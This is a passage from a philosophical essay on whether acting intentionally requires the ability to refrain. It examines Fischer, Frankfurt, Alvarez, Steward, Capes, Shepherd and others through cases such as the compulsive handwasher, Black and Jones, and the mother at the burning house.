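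The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Hypnosis or secret stimulation of the brain could produce behaviour that responds to reasons very well, but Fischer doesn't think the person would be responsible for it. He holds that a mechanism becomes a person's own when she takes responsibility for acting from it, which involves seeing herself as an agent whose choices affect the world. Fischer admits that many philosophers dislike this part of the theory, and says he could do without it if necessary.

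A reactive agent would refrain if she had a strong enough reason, but this doesn't show that she can refrain in her actual circumstances. If Ruth would leave the sink when the fire alarm went off, then whatever produces her washing is at least minimally reactive. She may still be unable to leave on an ordinary day, when there is no alarm. The test for reactivity concerns what she would do if her reasons were different, which doesn't settle whether she is able to stop at the time. Fischer says that imaginary scenarios help to describe the mechanism actually at work and don't show that the agent had access to an alternative. So guidance control involves something like a general ability to refrain, which a person can have while doing something she can't avoid at the time.

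Fischer offers guidance control as the kind of control that moral responsibility requires, but it would be an awkward condition on intentional action. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* lists phobias and drug addiction among the excusing factors it takes from Fischer and Ravizza. In such cases, something bypasses the person's decision-making, or her decision-making isn't responsive enough to reasons. An addict who crosses town to meet a dealer might then lack guidance control, although he surely crosses town intentionally. Ruth might lack it too, if her dread left her unmoved by almost any reason to leave the sink. That could be a good reason not to blame her, but it doesn't seem to show that she isn't washing her hands on purpose.

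So opponents of the refraining requirement can't simply replace it with guidance control. In their favourite examples of unavoidable action, the agent may have neither guidance control nor regulative control, as Fischer defines them. These opponents need a notion of control weak enough to include compulsive behaviour but strong enough to exclude the climber.

Defenders face a similar difficulty. Ayob (2020), in *Agency in the absence of reason responsiveness*, argues that impulsive behaviour in people with personality disorders is voluntary, if at all, only in a thin sense that doesn't imply culpability. Ayob points out that Pickard uses "voluntary action" in a stronger sense, in which acting voluntarily is enough for a person to be held responsible. The control that makes people responsible may well include the power to refrain. But if that is what "control" means, it is no longer obvious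 that all intentional action requires it.

Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, criticises Fischer and Ravizza on other grounds. (Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement.) Ovenden assumes that having guidance control of an action amounts to actually guiding it, and then describes an agent who acts intentionally and meets both of their conditions. The action comes from a process that is suitably responsive to reasons, and the agent has taken responsibility for that process, but intuitively the agent doesn't guide the action. Ovenden concludes that the two conditions are not sufficient for guidance control. It doesn't follow that a power to refrain is the missing condition, or that guidance requires one.

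If Ovenden's agent acts intentionally without guiding the action, then acting intentionally doesn't require guidance. Someone who understands control as guidance would have to either reject the first premise of the argument from control or deny that this agent acts intentionally.

### Frankfurt's coasting driver

Frankfurt had used the word "guidance" in *The Problem of Action* (1978), a paper about action rather than responsibility. He argued that a movement counts as an action because it is under the person's guidance while it is happening, not because of the mental states that caused it. Alvarez quotes his example of a spider, which moves its legs when it walks but not when a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern.

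Frankfurt begins with purposive behaviour, which adjusts to make up for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. Systems within the body guide some of this behaviour, such as changes in the size of our pupils. When the person herself guides the behaviour, it is an action.

A person can control an action without making any adjustments at the time. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, and may never touch the controls. The car's movement is still under his guidance because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and able to do so fairly effectively. Di Nucci explains why Frankfurt would want a passive kind of control. If acting meant controlling one's movements, and controlling them were one more thing a person had to do, the account would be circular.

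On Frankfurt's view, guidance includes a capacity to intervene. Alvarez argues from this that unavoidable action is impossible, because an agent who is wholly unable to intervene in what is happening isn't acting. She adds that this holds even if the agent has no wish to intervene, since what matters is whether he is in a position to. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci similarly takes guidance to involve being able to prevent, regulate, adjust or inhibit one's behaviour, and concludes that Frankfurt's theory of action is inconsistent with his 1969 argument.

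### Adjusting an action and abandoning it

Frankfurt's account, however, mostly describes adjusting one's behaviour, which is quite different from preventing it. The interventions he has in mind compensate for interference, and so tend to ensure that the agent accomplishes what she is doing. If the coasting car drifts towards the verge, its driver steers back onto the road, which shows that he can keep the descent on course but not that he can stop it.

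An ordinary driver can both guide a car and stop guiding it, so we need an example that separates the two abilities. Suppose that Anna's brakes fail on a long hill with no turnings. She can't stop the car, but she steers skilfully round every bend. Her intentional action is steering, and she could still avoid that by taking her hands off the wheel. Now suppose she is so frightened of crashing that she can't bring herself to let go. She steers just as well as before, noticing every bend and correcting every skid, so she guides the car in Frankfurt's sense even if she is unable to stop guiding it.

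Alvarez could say that Anna is able to let go but has every reason not to. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what fear does to people, and it doesn't follow from the fact that Anna is guiding the car.

*Agentially Controlled Action* describes how other philosophers have included the power to stop in their accounts. On Levy's account, acting requires the capacity and the opportunity to intentionally stop, and to intentionally continue, the bodily movements involved in what one is doing. Steward's 2012 book mentions a capacity to prevent a movement altogether, stop it in its tracks, reverse it, alter it "or otherwise affect" it. Because of the "or", an agent might qualify by being able to change a movement that she couldn't stop, which would fit Steward's view of the compulsive handwasher.

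Ruth can adjust what she is doing. If the soap slips she picks it up, and if the water is too hot she turns the tap. Some of these adjustments involve stopping something, since she has to stop rubbing her left hand to rinse it. So a person who guides a long and complicated action will nearly always be able to refrain from some parts of it. But being able to stop each part to get on with the next does not mean Ruth can stop washing.

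There is some psychological support for treating these as separate abilities. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, suggests that primates guide what they do by means of a central executive system, which coordinates other psychological processes. A macaque searching a bush for raspberries guides its attention from one spot to the next, but if a bright object suddenly appears, the object may capture the animal's attention without any guidance on its part. Buehler lists three functions of the executive system:

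- switching, which means abandoning one task and starting another
- keeping relevant memories active
- inhibiting distractions and strong automatic responses

This list gives defenders of the refraining requirement some support, because it includes abandoning a task. If Buehler is right, a healthy primate that can guide its behaviour can usually also abandon a task. But if the functions are distinct, switching might fail on some occasion while the others keep working. The animal would then pursue its task competently but be unable to stop. Buehler doesn't present the account as a set of necessary conditions for guidance, so the account doesn't rule this out.

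### Being able to intervene and actually intervening

*Agentially Controlled Action* argues that a capacity to intervene, whether by adjusting or by stopping, isn't enough to make a movement an action. Its main example is breathing. Most of the time the brainstem regulates our breathing, using sensors that track gases in the blood. We can take over at any moment, to sigh with impatience or to catch our breath after a run. If the capacity to take over were enough, every breath would be an action, perhaps even the breaths we take during sleep.

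Di Nucci and Levy anticipated problems of this kind. They point out that our control over blinking is limited, because nobody can hold off blinking forever, and Di Nucci says the same about breathing. The paper replies that other automatic movements don't have this limit. People who develop a fear of swallowing, for instance, can avoid it for long stretches, and a determined person could presumably override her automatic posture indefinitely. Yet nobody thinks this makes ordinary swallowing and posture actions.

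This weakens one reason for accepting the refraining requirement, though it is no objection to the requirement itself, which states only a necessary condition. A person who takes a deliberate breath could have refrained from it, but she could also have interrupted the automatic breath before it, so this power can't be what makes only the deliberate breath an action. The paper locates the difference in what the agent actually does as the movement unfolds. Even the coasting driver is watching the road and judging that she needn't brake. If she shut her eyes, or drifted off into thinking about an argument at work, she would no longer be in control of the car.

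On a view like this, control consists mostly in the guidance the agent actually exercises, much as it does for Fischer. But alternatives still play some part. When the paper explains why the climber isn't acting, it mentions that he can't decide to keep hold of the rope and can't suppress his trembling. It also draws on work by Chandra Sripada, who thinks that agents control their actions by continually choosing between options, often within a fraction of a second. If that is right, an agent needs options, but they could all be ways of carrying on, as when Ruth chooses which finger to scrub next.

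### Shepherd on control as repeatable success

Shepherd's *The Contours of Control* offers a general account of control that doesn't mention a power to refrain. Shepherd accepts that anyone who acts intentionally exercises some degree of control. On this account, an intention contains a plan, and an agent exercises control by making her behaviour match it. A basketball player may plan to square up to the basket, aim just beyond the front of the rim, follow through and score. The closer she comes to doing all this, the more control she exercises, provided her success isn't a fluke.

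Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run. The result matches his intention perfectly, but he has very little control, because he couldn't do it again if the ball came in an inch higher or one mile an hour faster. Shepherd therefore measures a person's control by how often she would succeed across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances. In one example, Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in each of 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, so his degree of control for hitting the bullseye is 0.11. He lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his degrees of control for those outcomes are 0.46 and 0.82.

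The definition includes only circumstances in which the agent has the intention and tries to carry it out, so occasions on which she drops the intention don't count. Bill's score would be the same even if he were unable to stop throwing darts. On Shepherd's account, then, a person could have excellent control in carrying out a plan without being able to abandon it, and the second premise of the argument from control would be false.

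Ruth plans to soap each finger, scrub and rinse until her hands feel clean. She would probably succeed even if the tap were stiff, the soap ran out or a colleague interrupted her, so she has a good deal of control in carrying out this plan. But if she planned instead to rinse once and go back to her desk, she might succeed in very few of a hundred attempts.

Shepherd uses the term "interfering motivation" for a desire, urge or fear that tends to undermine an intention the person already has. In Shepherd's example, a married couple, Jim and Kim, love strong beer and are both trying to lose weight. Jim intends to lose 15 pounds in a month but keeps giving in to the beer and loses only seven. Kim has the same desire but manages it, and loses the ten pounds she intended to lose. Ruth's dread of contamination interferes with her plan to leave and sustains her plan to wash, so she can have very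 little control in carrying out the first plan and a lot in carrying out the second.

This helps explain why the argument from control is attractive. When people say that Ruth isn't in control of herself, they mean that she can't carry out the plan she would prefer, and they may be right. But she has plenty of control over the washing, which is what distinguishes her from Jim in the earthquake.

Alvarez could object that Shepherd has described a skill and left out the agent. A guided missile corrects its course for wind and reliably reaches its target, but nobody thinks it acts intentionally. Perhaps the same is true of a person who can't drop her intention. But a missile also lacks beliefs, reasons and any idea of what it is doing, so this comparison has the same weakness as the comparison with reflexes. To show that the power to refrain is what matters, a defender of the requirement needs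 an example of someone who has a reason and a plan, carries out the plan attentively and lacks only the power to refrain. If such a person clearly wasn't acting, that would be good evidence for the requirement, but if she clearly was, the requirement would be false.

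## Thought experiments that remove the alternative

Philosophers have tried to construct such a person by leaving her reasons and plans alone while the alternative is removed by something outside her, such as a lock, a scientist with access to her brain, or a gunman.

### Locke's locked room

In Locke's original version, a man is carried into a room while asleep and locked in. He wakes to find himself with someone he has been longing to see and talk to, and he stays, not knowing that the room is locked. Locke thought he stays voluntarily but not freely. If he stays intentionally, the case looks like a counterexample to the refraining requirement.

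Alvarez, in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, accepts that the man stays and that he had no opportunity to leave. But she thinks his agency lies in choosing to stay, and that he could have chosen to leave. He would have made that choice by trying the door, even though he couldn't have carried it out. To support this, she imagines that he had promised to be somewhere else that evening. Since he couldn't have left, it would be odd to call his staying negligent, but we could still say he was negligent in choosing to stay.

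The reply is slightly awkward for Alvarez, because she doesn't think a choice must be a separate event. The man's choosing to stay may just be his staying and being aware that he is staying. So the same hour of conversation was avoidable if we call it "choosing to stay" and unavoidable if we call it "staying". An opponent may feel that she has changed the subject.

Still, her conclusion seems right. Like the faulty steering in Fischer's car, the lock determines where the man ends up but not what he intentionally does. A better counterexample would therefore have to include something that interferes with his choice, as well as a locked door.

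### Black and Jones

The best-known attempt to remove the alternative is in Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, ranks it among the most influential arguments in contemporary philosophy.

The usual examples of people who couldn't have done otherwise involve coercion, hypnosis or inner compulsion, where the same thing makes the person act and makes it impossible for her not to. Frankfurt wanted to separate the two. He began with a man called Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons and is then threatened with something terrible unless he does it. One version of Jones is so stubborn that threats have no effect on him. Another panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts out of terror alone. A third is reasonable and would have given in to the threat, but in fact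 acts only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks this third man is fully responsible for what he does, because the threat played no part in it.

An obvious objection is that he could have defied the threat and taken the punishment. Frankfurt changes the example rather than judging how strong this objection is.

A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, which later writers often take to be killing someone called Smith. Black would rather keep his involvement hidden, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He is an excellent judge of what Jones will decide. Perhaps Jones's face has always twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. If Jones were going to decide against killing Smith, Black would make sure that Jones decided to do it and did it. But Black never has to intervene, because Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons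 and does so.

Frankfurt lets his readers choose what Black would have done, as long as they think it would have made Jones unable to do otherwise. Black might have made a terrible threat, used a potion or hypnosis to give Jones an irresistible compulsion, or directly manipulated the processes in his brain and nerves. Frankfurt concludes that Jones had no alternative, yet is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's presence made no difference to what happened.

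### What the case must show about action

Frankfurt argues against the principle of alternate possibilities, which is about moral responsibility. He assumes that Jones acts, and his critics agree. To use the case against the refraining requirement, we can drop the claim about responsibility, but we need to show that Jones lacked the ability, at the time, to refrain from the very thing he did intentionally.

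For Jones to have no alternative to shooting Smith, Black must be able to ensure that *Jones* shoots him and cannot help doing so. It isn't enough that Smith would have died anyway, though Alvarez points out that Frankfurt sometimes writes as if Black only had to guarantee an effect. Suppose Black would have intervened by pressing Jones's finger against the trigger. Then Black would have shot Smith, so Jones could have refrained from shooting him.

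But then the story about what Black would have done already includes an unavoidable action. Someone who finds that part of the story believable has a counterexample to the refraining requirement before we consider what Jones actually does, while someone who accepts the requirement will say that part is impossible. So Black's waiting in the background is much less useful here than it was to Frankfurt. Frankfurt needed a responsible agent, and the Jones who acts for his own reasons is a much better candidate than the Jones whom Black manipulates, but the dispute about action is mostly about the manipulated Jones.

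Fischer suggests a version in which Black doesn't have to make Jones do anything. If Jones were going to decide against shooting Smith, Black would use a machine to kill Jones instantly, so Jones can either shoot Smith or do nothing at all. Alvarez replies that Jones could still have refrained, since whether he shot Smith depended on whether he decided to. She doesn't think refraining requires a mental act of deciding not to, so it doesn't matter that the machine would have prevented that act.

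This is a fairly undemanding notion of refraining. If refraining has to be an exercise of agency, as it does under the refraining requirement, it matters when the machine would have gone off. If it responds to Jones's beginning to hold back, he can refrain before it kills him. But if it responds to an involuntary twitch, he might die before he could do anything that counts as refraining, much as Ruth doesn't refrain from washing if she knocks herself out on the way to the sink. A defender of the requirement would find this second version harder to dismiss.

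Alvarez also discusses a case by David Hunt that involves no machine. By chance, every pathway in Jones's brain is blocked except the one his thoughts were going to follow anyway, which leads to murder. She asks why the activity along that pathway couldn't stop. If it could, Jones might be able to refrain without another pathway, so Hunt has not ruled out refraining. But activity stopping in Jones's brain doesn't sound much like an exercise of his agency.

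### Whether Black could make Jones act

The simpler of Alvarez's two main objections to Frankfurt's own case is that someone who would have done a thing either way might still have been able to avoid doing it. Suppose a man went to London by train, and would have gone by coach if he hadn't taken the train. It doesn't follow that he couldn't have avoided going. Similarly, if Jones would have killed Smith with or without Black's intervention, it doesn't follow that he was unable to refrain. Frankfurt needs the further claim that Jones could not have resisted the intervention.

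According to Alvarez, Vihvelin thinks even this would not be enough. Black could make Jones act unavoidably if he intervened, but in the actual situation he does nothing. Alvarez is inclined to agree, though her own argument doesn't depend on this point. A defender of the refraining requirement could say the same about Fischer's machine, which never goes off.

She also objects that the intervention might not produce an action at all. Black could cause Jones's limbs to move, as the earthquake did with Jim's, but that is different from causing Jones to move them.

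Frankfurt's supporters reply that Black would cause Jones to *decide*, and that Jones's movements would follow from his decision. Alvarez asks what would make the event in Jones's brain a decision. Jones might say that he had decided, but his saying so could be another effect of the manipulation. Black might copy the exact pattern of brain activity that occurs whenever Jones makes such a decision, but the copied pattern may not be a decision, just as a copied arm movement is not a wave. The supposed decision would not come from Jones's reasoning or from his emotional response to anything. Normally we could check whether he goes on to do what he decided, but here that would be circular, because the supposed decision was meant to show that his movements were actions.

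This is persuasive if Black produces only the last step, but much less so if he starts earlier. Suppose he fills Jones with hatred for Smith and then leaves him to think. Jones might deliberate, decide to kill Smith and find a gun without further help. Capes argues along these lines that, if motives depend closely enough on brain activity, Black could produce wants and intentions that would then lead Jones to act.

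Alvarez can accept that this Jones acts and deny that his hatred is irresistible. She presents her opponents with a dilemma. If Black causes Jones to act, then Jones can refrain, because otherwise it wouldn't be his action. If Black has total control, then Jones can't refrain, but he isn't acting either. The second half of the dilemma is plausible when Black is working Jones's body like a puppet. The first half assumes that no motive could be strong enough to take away the power to refrain, which is much of what is in dispute.

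Capes also describes a case in which Black wouldn't need to cause a decision. Jones already intends to kill Smith. If Jones hesitated, Black would deactivate the parts of Jones's brain that he would need to become sufficiently motivated to stop. Jones would then carry out an intention that he had formed himself. Alvarez's complaint about artificial decisions doesn't apply here, and she sees no conceptual problem in Black *preventing* Jones from deciding against the killing. The weak point is that Capes has to show that someone who cannot acquire a motive for refraining is unable to refrain. He defends this claim with a separate argument about motivation.

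### Steward's reply

Steward discusses a version in which Black wants Jones to vote for Clinton rather than Bush. If Jones were about to consider voting for Bush, he would blush, and Black would step in. Fischer grants that Jones might have blushed, but he calls such an alternative a mere "flicker". Jones doesn't control his blushing, and it is hard to see how the possibility of a blush could help make him responsible for his vote.

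Steward replies that philosophers have two reasons for caring about alternatives. One is fairness, since it seems unfair to blame someone who had no way to avoid blame. If that were the only reason, Fischer would be right to ask for a more substantial alternative. The other is that Jones must be the agent of his vote. Steward thinks this requires only that he was able not to exercise the power he exercised in voting. If he hadn't exercised it, Black would have made Jones's brain and body go through the motions of deciding and voting, but Jones would not have voted, because what happened would have been Black's doing.

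So Steward concedes that Frankfurt refuted the principle of alternate possibilities as he stated it. She proposes that people are responsible for what they have done only if they exercised a two-way power in doing it. Jones meets this condition when he votes for his own reasons.

Steward's concession is a problem for anyone who wants to use her reply to defend the refraining requirement. She says that the alternative she means isn't "the possibility of freely choosing to refrain", because Black may be able to prevent Jones from making that choice. Yet she counts his vote as an action. If she is right about both, then Jones votes intentionally even though he may have been unable to refrain, in the sense of leaving Clinton's box blank as an exercise of his agency. Her own view would survive, since it only requires that an agent be able not to use her power, but the case would count against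 the stronger requirement.

Steward's own view also needs more support. Shabo, responding to an earlier version of the reply, doubts she has shown that Jones has a *power* not to perform his action, since there may only be a possibility that it doesn't occur. Steward aims only to show that her idea of agency is appealing, and she acknowledges that many compatibilists say they don't find it appealing at all.

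### Manipulation and guidance from outside

There may be a reason unrelated to refraining to deny that Black's puppet acts. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) discusses a case by Derk Pereboom in which neuroscientists can manipulate a man called Plum by remote control. Just before Plum starts to consider whether to murder Ms White, they press a button that makes him reason more selfishly. They know this will guarantee that he decides to kill her, which he would not otherwise have done. Pereboom thinks that Plum acts but isn't responsible, whereas Buckareff thinks that Plum does not even decide intentionally.

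The argument starts from a case imagined by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a person's intentions from his brain and then produces the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The person's body does what he intended, but only because the neurophysiologist decided that it should. Many philosophers deny that the person is acting. Buckareff argues that the process leading to Plum's decision has the same structure, because it begins with Plum's intention to make up his mind and passes through the neuroscientists' intentions.

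On Buckareff's theory, intentional agency has two conditions. The agent must form an intention in response to reasons, without outside interference, and must then guide the process until the intention has been carried out. Plum meets the first condition because he intends to make up his mind. He fails the second because the neuroscientists guide the process to the result they want. He could still make decisions with a device in his brain if it reliably did the work of tissue lost to brain damage, because it would function as part of him and would not serve anyone else's goals.

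At first sight this helps Alvarez and Steward. Buckareff isn't writing about Frankfurt's case, but the same reasoning suggests that Jones would not be acting if Black manipulated him as the neuroscientists manipulate Plum. In one sense, then, Jones could have avoided killing Smith, because he would not have been the killer if Black had stepped in.

But Buckareff reaches this verdict without mentioning the power to refrain. In his view, Plum is disqualified because other people are guiding him. He thinks it makes no difference whether their intervention necessitates the outcome or only makes it more likely, and he assumes that people can act intentionally even if determinism is true. This weakens one of the main attractions of the refraining requirement. When we imagine Black in total control of Jones, we may well feel that Jones has stopped acting, but we have imagined him both unable to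 refrain and under someone else's guidance. Either could explain the feeling. To test the requirement, we need a case in which the agent can't refrain but nobody else is guiding her.

Suppose we adapt Capes's last version of the Jones case so that a blood clot, rather than Black, disables the parts of Jones's brain he would need to change his mind. Nobody is now using Jones to pursue a goal. He formed the intention himself, and he still aims the gun and adjusts his grip. He seems able to meet both of Buckareff's conditions, even if he can no longer refrain. The same is true of Ruth, since nobody else controls her hands even if her dread leaves her unable to stop washing.

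Buckareff may also be wrong about Plum. Pereboom points out that bad news about a football team can make a person more selfish for a while without stopping him from acting. Buckareff replies that nobody uses the news to steer him towards a particular result. This difference may matter more to whom we blame than to whether Plum decides. The neuroscientists press their button before Plum starts to deliberate, and Pereboom intends the reasoning that follows to have the usual pattern of an agent's reasoning. Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who produces each movement himself, leaves much less for the agent to do. If Plum does decide, then Black might be able to cause a genuine decision, which would weaken Alvarez's argument.

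### The bank teller

A threat avoids these complications because it works by giving the agent a reason to act. Alvarez argues that this is also why a threat can't make an action unavoidable. We threaten people because what they do is up to them, and a threat makes refusal very unattractive but not impossible. She thinks this becomes clear when the demanded act is as terrible as the threatened penalty. If someone says he will torture your child unless you torture another child, your situation is appalling because you do have a choice.

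In *Agency and Two-way Powers*, Alvarez considers pain so extreme that nobody could hold out against it. She argues that if such pain exists, it shows that people will always choose to end it, not that they are unable to choose anything else. She adds that the only way to measure a person's capacity to resist is to see whether she does resist.

Capes describes a robber holding a bank teller at gunpoint. The teller knows that the robber means what he says. His gang has been robbing banks all over the city, and last week they shot a teller who refused to cooperate. She isn't especially brave, she is overwhelmed with fear, and she sees no reason to refuse. Defying the robber is unthinkable to her, so she hands over the money at once.

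Capes admits that the case, as described so far, leaves open whether she could have refused. But he thinks we can make her unable to refuse by supposing that she had no motive at all for keeping the money and that nothing could have given her one in time. She would still have handed it over intentionally.

Capes argues that handing over the money was her action even if fear left her unable to refuse. A defender of the refraining requirement might reply that, in that case, it was no more her action than blinking is. Capes agrees that simply insisting it was her action would beg the question, so he points out that she did it intentionally and for a reason, to avoid being shot, which isn't true of a twitch.

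This seems a fair way to argue, because we can recognise her reason without first deciding whether she could have refused. She knows what she is doing, and she would presumably stop if she noticed that the gun was a toy. The case would be different if she were so terrified that her hands pushed the money across before she realised it. To reply that she can't be acting because she couldn't refrain would beg the question by assuming the refraining requirement.

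It is less clear that Capes is entitled to say she couldn't refuse. Alvarez objects to thought experiments that simply stipulate that an action is unavoidable. She wants a believable account of how it could be unavoidable that doesn't assume the point at issue. Shabo thinks that anyone who believes determinism would make everything unavoidable can't reasonably demand this, since they must agree that Black could make Jones's behaviour unavoidable simply by determining it. But Alvarez takes no side on determinism, so she can reasonably ask for such an account.

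Capes does have an explanation, though it concerns the teller's motives rather than the gun. Alvarez's point about measurement doesn't refute it. If we can tell whether a frightened person was able to resist only by seeing whether she did, the teller's compliance doesn't show whether she was able to refuse. The braver teller across town doesn't settle the question either, since one person may be unable to do what another managed.

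So neither side has to beg the question about the teller. Their disagreement is largely about whether a person's motives can ever take away her ability to do anything else. The gunman matters to that dispute only because he frightens the teller, and Ruth can be as frightened of a door handle as the teller is of him.

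## When motivation leaves no alternative

Capes's main example of an unavoidable action, which he traces to a 1980 paper by Susan Wolf, is a mother who learns that her two children are inside a burning house and runs in. She badly wants to save them, intends to do it immediately, and never considers staying outside. Nobody is threatening her or interfering with her brain, and she has no mental disorder.

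The mother's running in is as clear a case of intentional action as any. She has an excellent reason for it, she knows what she is doing, and she would presumably step round a fallen beam to reach the stairs. Alvarez and Capes agree that she acts but disagree about whether she could have stayed outside.

### A missing motive or a missing ability

Alvarez argues in *Agency and Two-way Powers* that the mother could have stayed out of the house. If someone had told her that running in would make her children more likely to die, she would surely have stayed out, though she might still have felt a strong pull towards the house. Alvarez concludes that the mother had the ability and the opportunity to stay out all along. The warning would only have given her a motive to do so.

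This reasoning depends on the difference between having an ability and exercising it. A French speaker with no reason to speak French today won't speak it, but she still can. Alvarez thinks refraining works in the same way. An opponent who says that the mother couldn't have stayed out, given her motives, is treating motives as conditions for having an ability, when they are only conditions for exercising it.

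Alvarez argues that even if the mother couldn't have had any other motives, it follows only that she *would* not have acted differently. A rational agent will choose in line with her motives, but the choice is still up to her. Alvarez adds that an action the agent's motives don't necessitate may be a matter of choice rather than chance, though she admits that this needs a fuller defence.

The French speaker is a convenient example for Alvarez because we could easily give her a motive to speak French, for instance by introducing her to someone from Lyon. It is less obvious what to say about a person who lacks a motive and cannot acquire one.

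### The mother and the library book

Capes thinks such a person is unable to refrain, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To refrain intentionally from running in, the mother would have needed a change in her motives.
2. In her circumstances, no such change was possible.
3. If a person needs something in order to do an act, and circumstances prevent her from getting it, she isn't in a position to do the act, and so lacks the in-the-moment ability to do it.
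4. So the mother lacked the in-the-moment ability to refrain intentionally from running in.

Capes says that intentional omissions have explanations, just as intentional actions do, which is why the mother would have needed a change in her motives to deliberately stay where she was. If she had been desperate to run in, had nothing against it, and had still deliberately stayed, there would have to be a reason. Perhaps she lost her nerve, or it occurred to her that the firefighters would do better. When people say things like "I really wanted to go to the movies, but I just didn't", Capes thinks they usually mean that the explanation, such as that they felt like staying at home, is too dull to mention.

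Capes stipulates that the mother's motives could not have changed. Reminding herself of the danger wouldn't have deterred her, nobody was nearby to warn her, and she was in no state to change her mind spontaneously. To show that people can be unable to change their motives, he imagines someone offering him five dollars to jump from a tenth-storey window onto an empty parking lot within the next minute. He might jump if the building were on fire, but he is confident that nothing he could tell himself in that minute would get him to do it for five dollars.

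Capes illustrates the principle in the third step with Jonah, a student who needs a library book to finish an assignment due tomorrow. Somebody else has borrowed the only copy. If Jonah can't get the book, he isn't in a position to finish on time, however capable he is. Capes also uses the example to answer Alvarez's point about the warning. Jonah would finish if somebody handed him the book, but that doesn't make it up to him whether he finishes when nobody will. In the same way, the mother would have stayed out if somebody had warned her, but nobody was there to do it.

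She might still have tripped on the way and failed to run in. Capes therefore adds a guardian angel who keeps toys out of her path, so that she can't avoid running in even by accident. A critic of the refraining requirement doesn't need the angel, because tripping would not count as refraining from running in.

The argument is valid and its premises are mostly easy to defend, so much depends on whether lacking a motive is really like lacking a library book. Jonah wants to finish and is frustrated by the missing book, whereas the mother isn't trying to stay outside and finding that she lacks the means. Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, suggests why this difference might matter. When Freddy goes to an ice-cream van, his options are the flavours on sale. His tastes help determine which flavour he picks, but not which ones are available. On this picture, staying outside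 was one of the mother's options, and her love for her children explains why she didn't take it. Knowles is defending a compatibilist view of free will rather than a theory of action, but the point suits Alvarez's view well.

Alvarez's argument works best for ordinary preferences. Freddy may dislike pistachio ice cream, but he could order it to please a friend. If the smell made him panic and run, we might doubt that ordering it was one of his options, even if the van had plenty. A person's own condition can also stop her from using a skill, as sleep does with Capes's concert pianist. Alvarez can treat the mother's case differently because the mother is awake, while sleep prevents the pianist from choosing anything. But Alvarez then has to maintain that no motive, however strong, can stop a waking person from making a particular choice.

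### How often people are stuck with their motives

Capes's argument depends on the claim that the mother's motives couldn't have changed. Without that claim, it would commit a fallacy that Fischer and Ravizza identified in *When the Will Is Free* (1992). A person who lacks something she needs for an act may still be able to do it, because she may be able to get what she lacks. Nobody can sit and stand at the same time, but a man who is sitting down can usually stand up. Similarly, it may be impossible to do something without any desire to do it, but someone who has no such desire may be able to acquire one.

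Fischer and Ravizza were criticising Peter van Inwagen's argument that anyone who thinks determinism would rule out free will should also think that people are rarely able to do otherwise, even if determinism is false. One of his examples is Nightingale, who is anxiously waiting for a telephone call. When the phone rings, he badly wants to answer it and has no desire not to. Van Inwagen reasons that Nightingale has no choice at that moment about wanting to answer, and no choice about the fact that he will answer if he wants to this badly and has no desire against it. Van Inwagen infers that Nightingale has no choice about answering.

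Van Inwagen argues the same way about acts that a person considers morally indefensible and the many things people do without reflection because they are obviously the thing to do. On his view, people have an alternative only when they are torn, for example between duty and inclination. According to Vander Laan (2001), in *A Regress Argument for Restrictive Incompatibilism*, van Inwagen has estimated that such occasions arise about three times a week for most people.

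Fischer and Ravizza reply that Nightingale could start to wonder whether he is free to let the phone ring, and that this worry could give him a reason to wait until the fifth ring, just to prove that he can. If he can summon this desire and try to act on it, and would succeed if he tried, then he can refrain from answering at once, even though he actually has no wish to. They find it extremely implausible that people generally lack this power. They also deny that thinking an act indefensible makes a person unable to do it. The young Augustine stole pears because stealing was wrong, and Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov murders a pawnbroker largely to find out whether he dares.

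Vander Laan defends van Inwagen's conclusion with a regress. The regress starts from the assumption that nobody acts without some desire to do so. If a man with no desire to ignore the phone deliberately summons one, that is itself an action, so he needs a desire to summon it. If he lacks that desire too, he has to summon it, which takes a further desire, and so on. People rarely have even a desire to acquire a desire to ignore the phone, and nobody can form an infinite series of desires before it stops ringing. Vander Laan thinks people might be free more often than van Inwagen supposes, but even thirty-two occasions a day, each lasting less than a minute, would take up less than four percent of our waking hours.

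The regress shows at most that a person can't deliberately create a desire out of nothing, and people seldom have to. The man at his desk may have a faint wish to finish his sentence, and he could dwell on it until it was strong enough to keep him from the phone. Vander Laan doubts that such weak desires help, but he still counts them among his opponents' most promising resources.

Both sides of this dispute create a problem for the refraining requirement. Answering the phone is a clear example of intentional action. If van Inwagen is right about how rarely people can do otherwise, anyone who accepts the requirement has to say that people hardly ever act intentionally, which is a good reason to reject it. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, people's motives rarely leave them without an alternative, but a single case is enough for a counterexample. They grant that some acts are "unwillable",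 meaning that a particular person can't bring himself to choose them, and they accept Daniel Dennett's claim that he would be unable to torture innocent people for a small sum of money. Capes suspects that such situations are more common than Fischer and Ravizza think and less common than van Inwagen thinks. His own argument doesn't use van Inwagen's rule for inferring that a person has no choice about something.

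Nightingale's alternative also depends on having a few rings of the phone in which to wonder about free will, and on being calm enough to do so. The mother has neither the time nor the calm, so Capes can accept what Fischer and Ravizza say about ordinary cases and still hold that she had no alternative.

Ruth is a less straightforward example than the mother because she already has a motive for refraining. She knows the washing is excessive and wants to get back to her desk. Capes's first step therefore doesn't apply to her as it stands. He would have to say that her motive is too weak and that she can't strengthen it, which requires a further principle about how strong a motive has to be. Vander Laan formulates one, on which people do something only if they want to do it more than they want to do anything they think would prevent it. He also mentions the reply that people may sometimes do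 their duty by concentrating on it, even though their inclination against it remains stronger. If so, Ruth might be able to leave the sink while still wanting more strongly to stay.

### What would have happened if she had chosen differently

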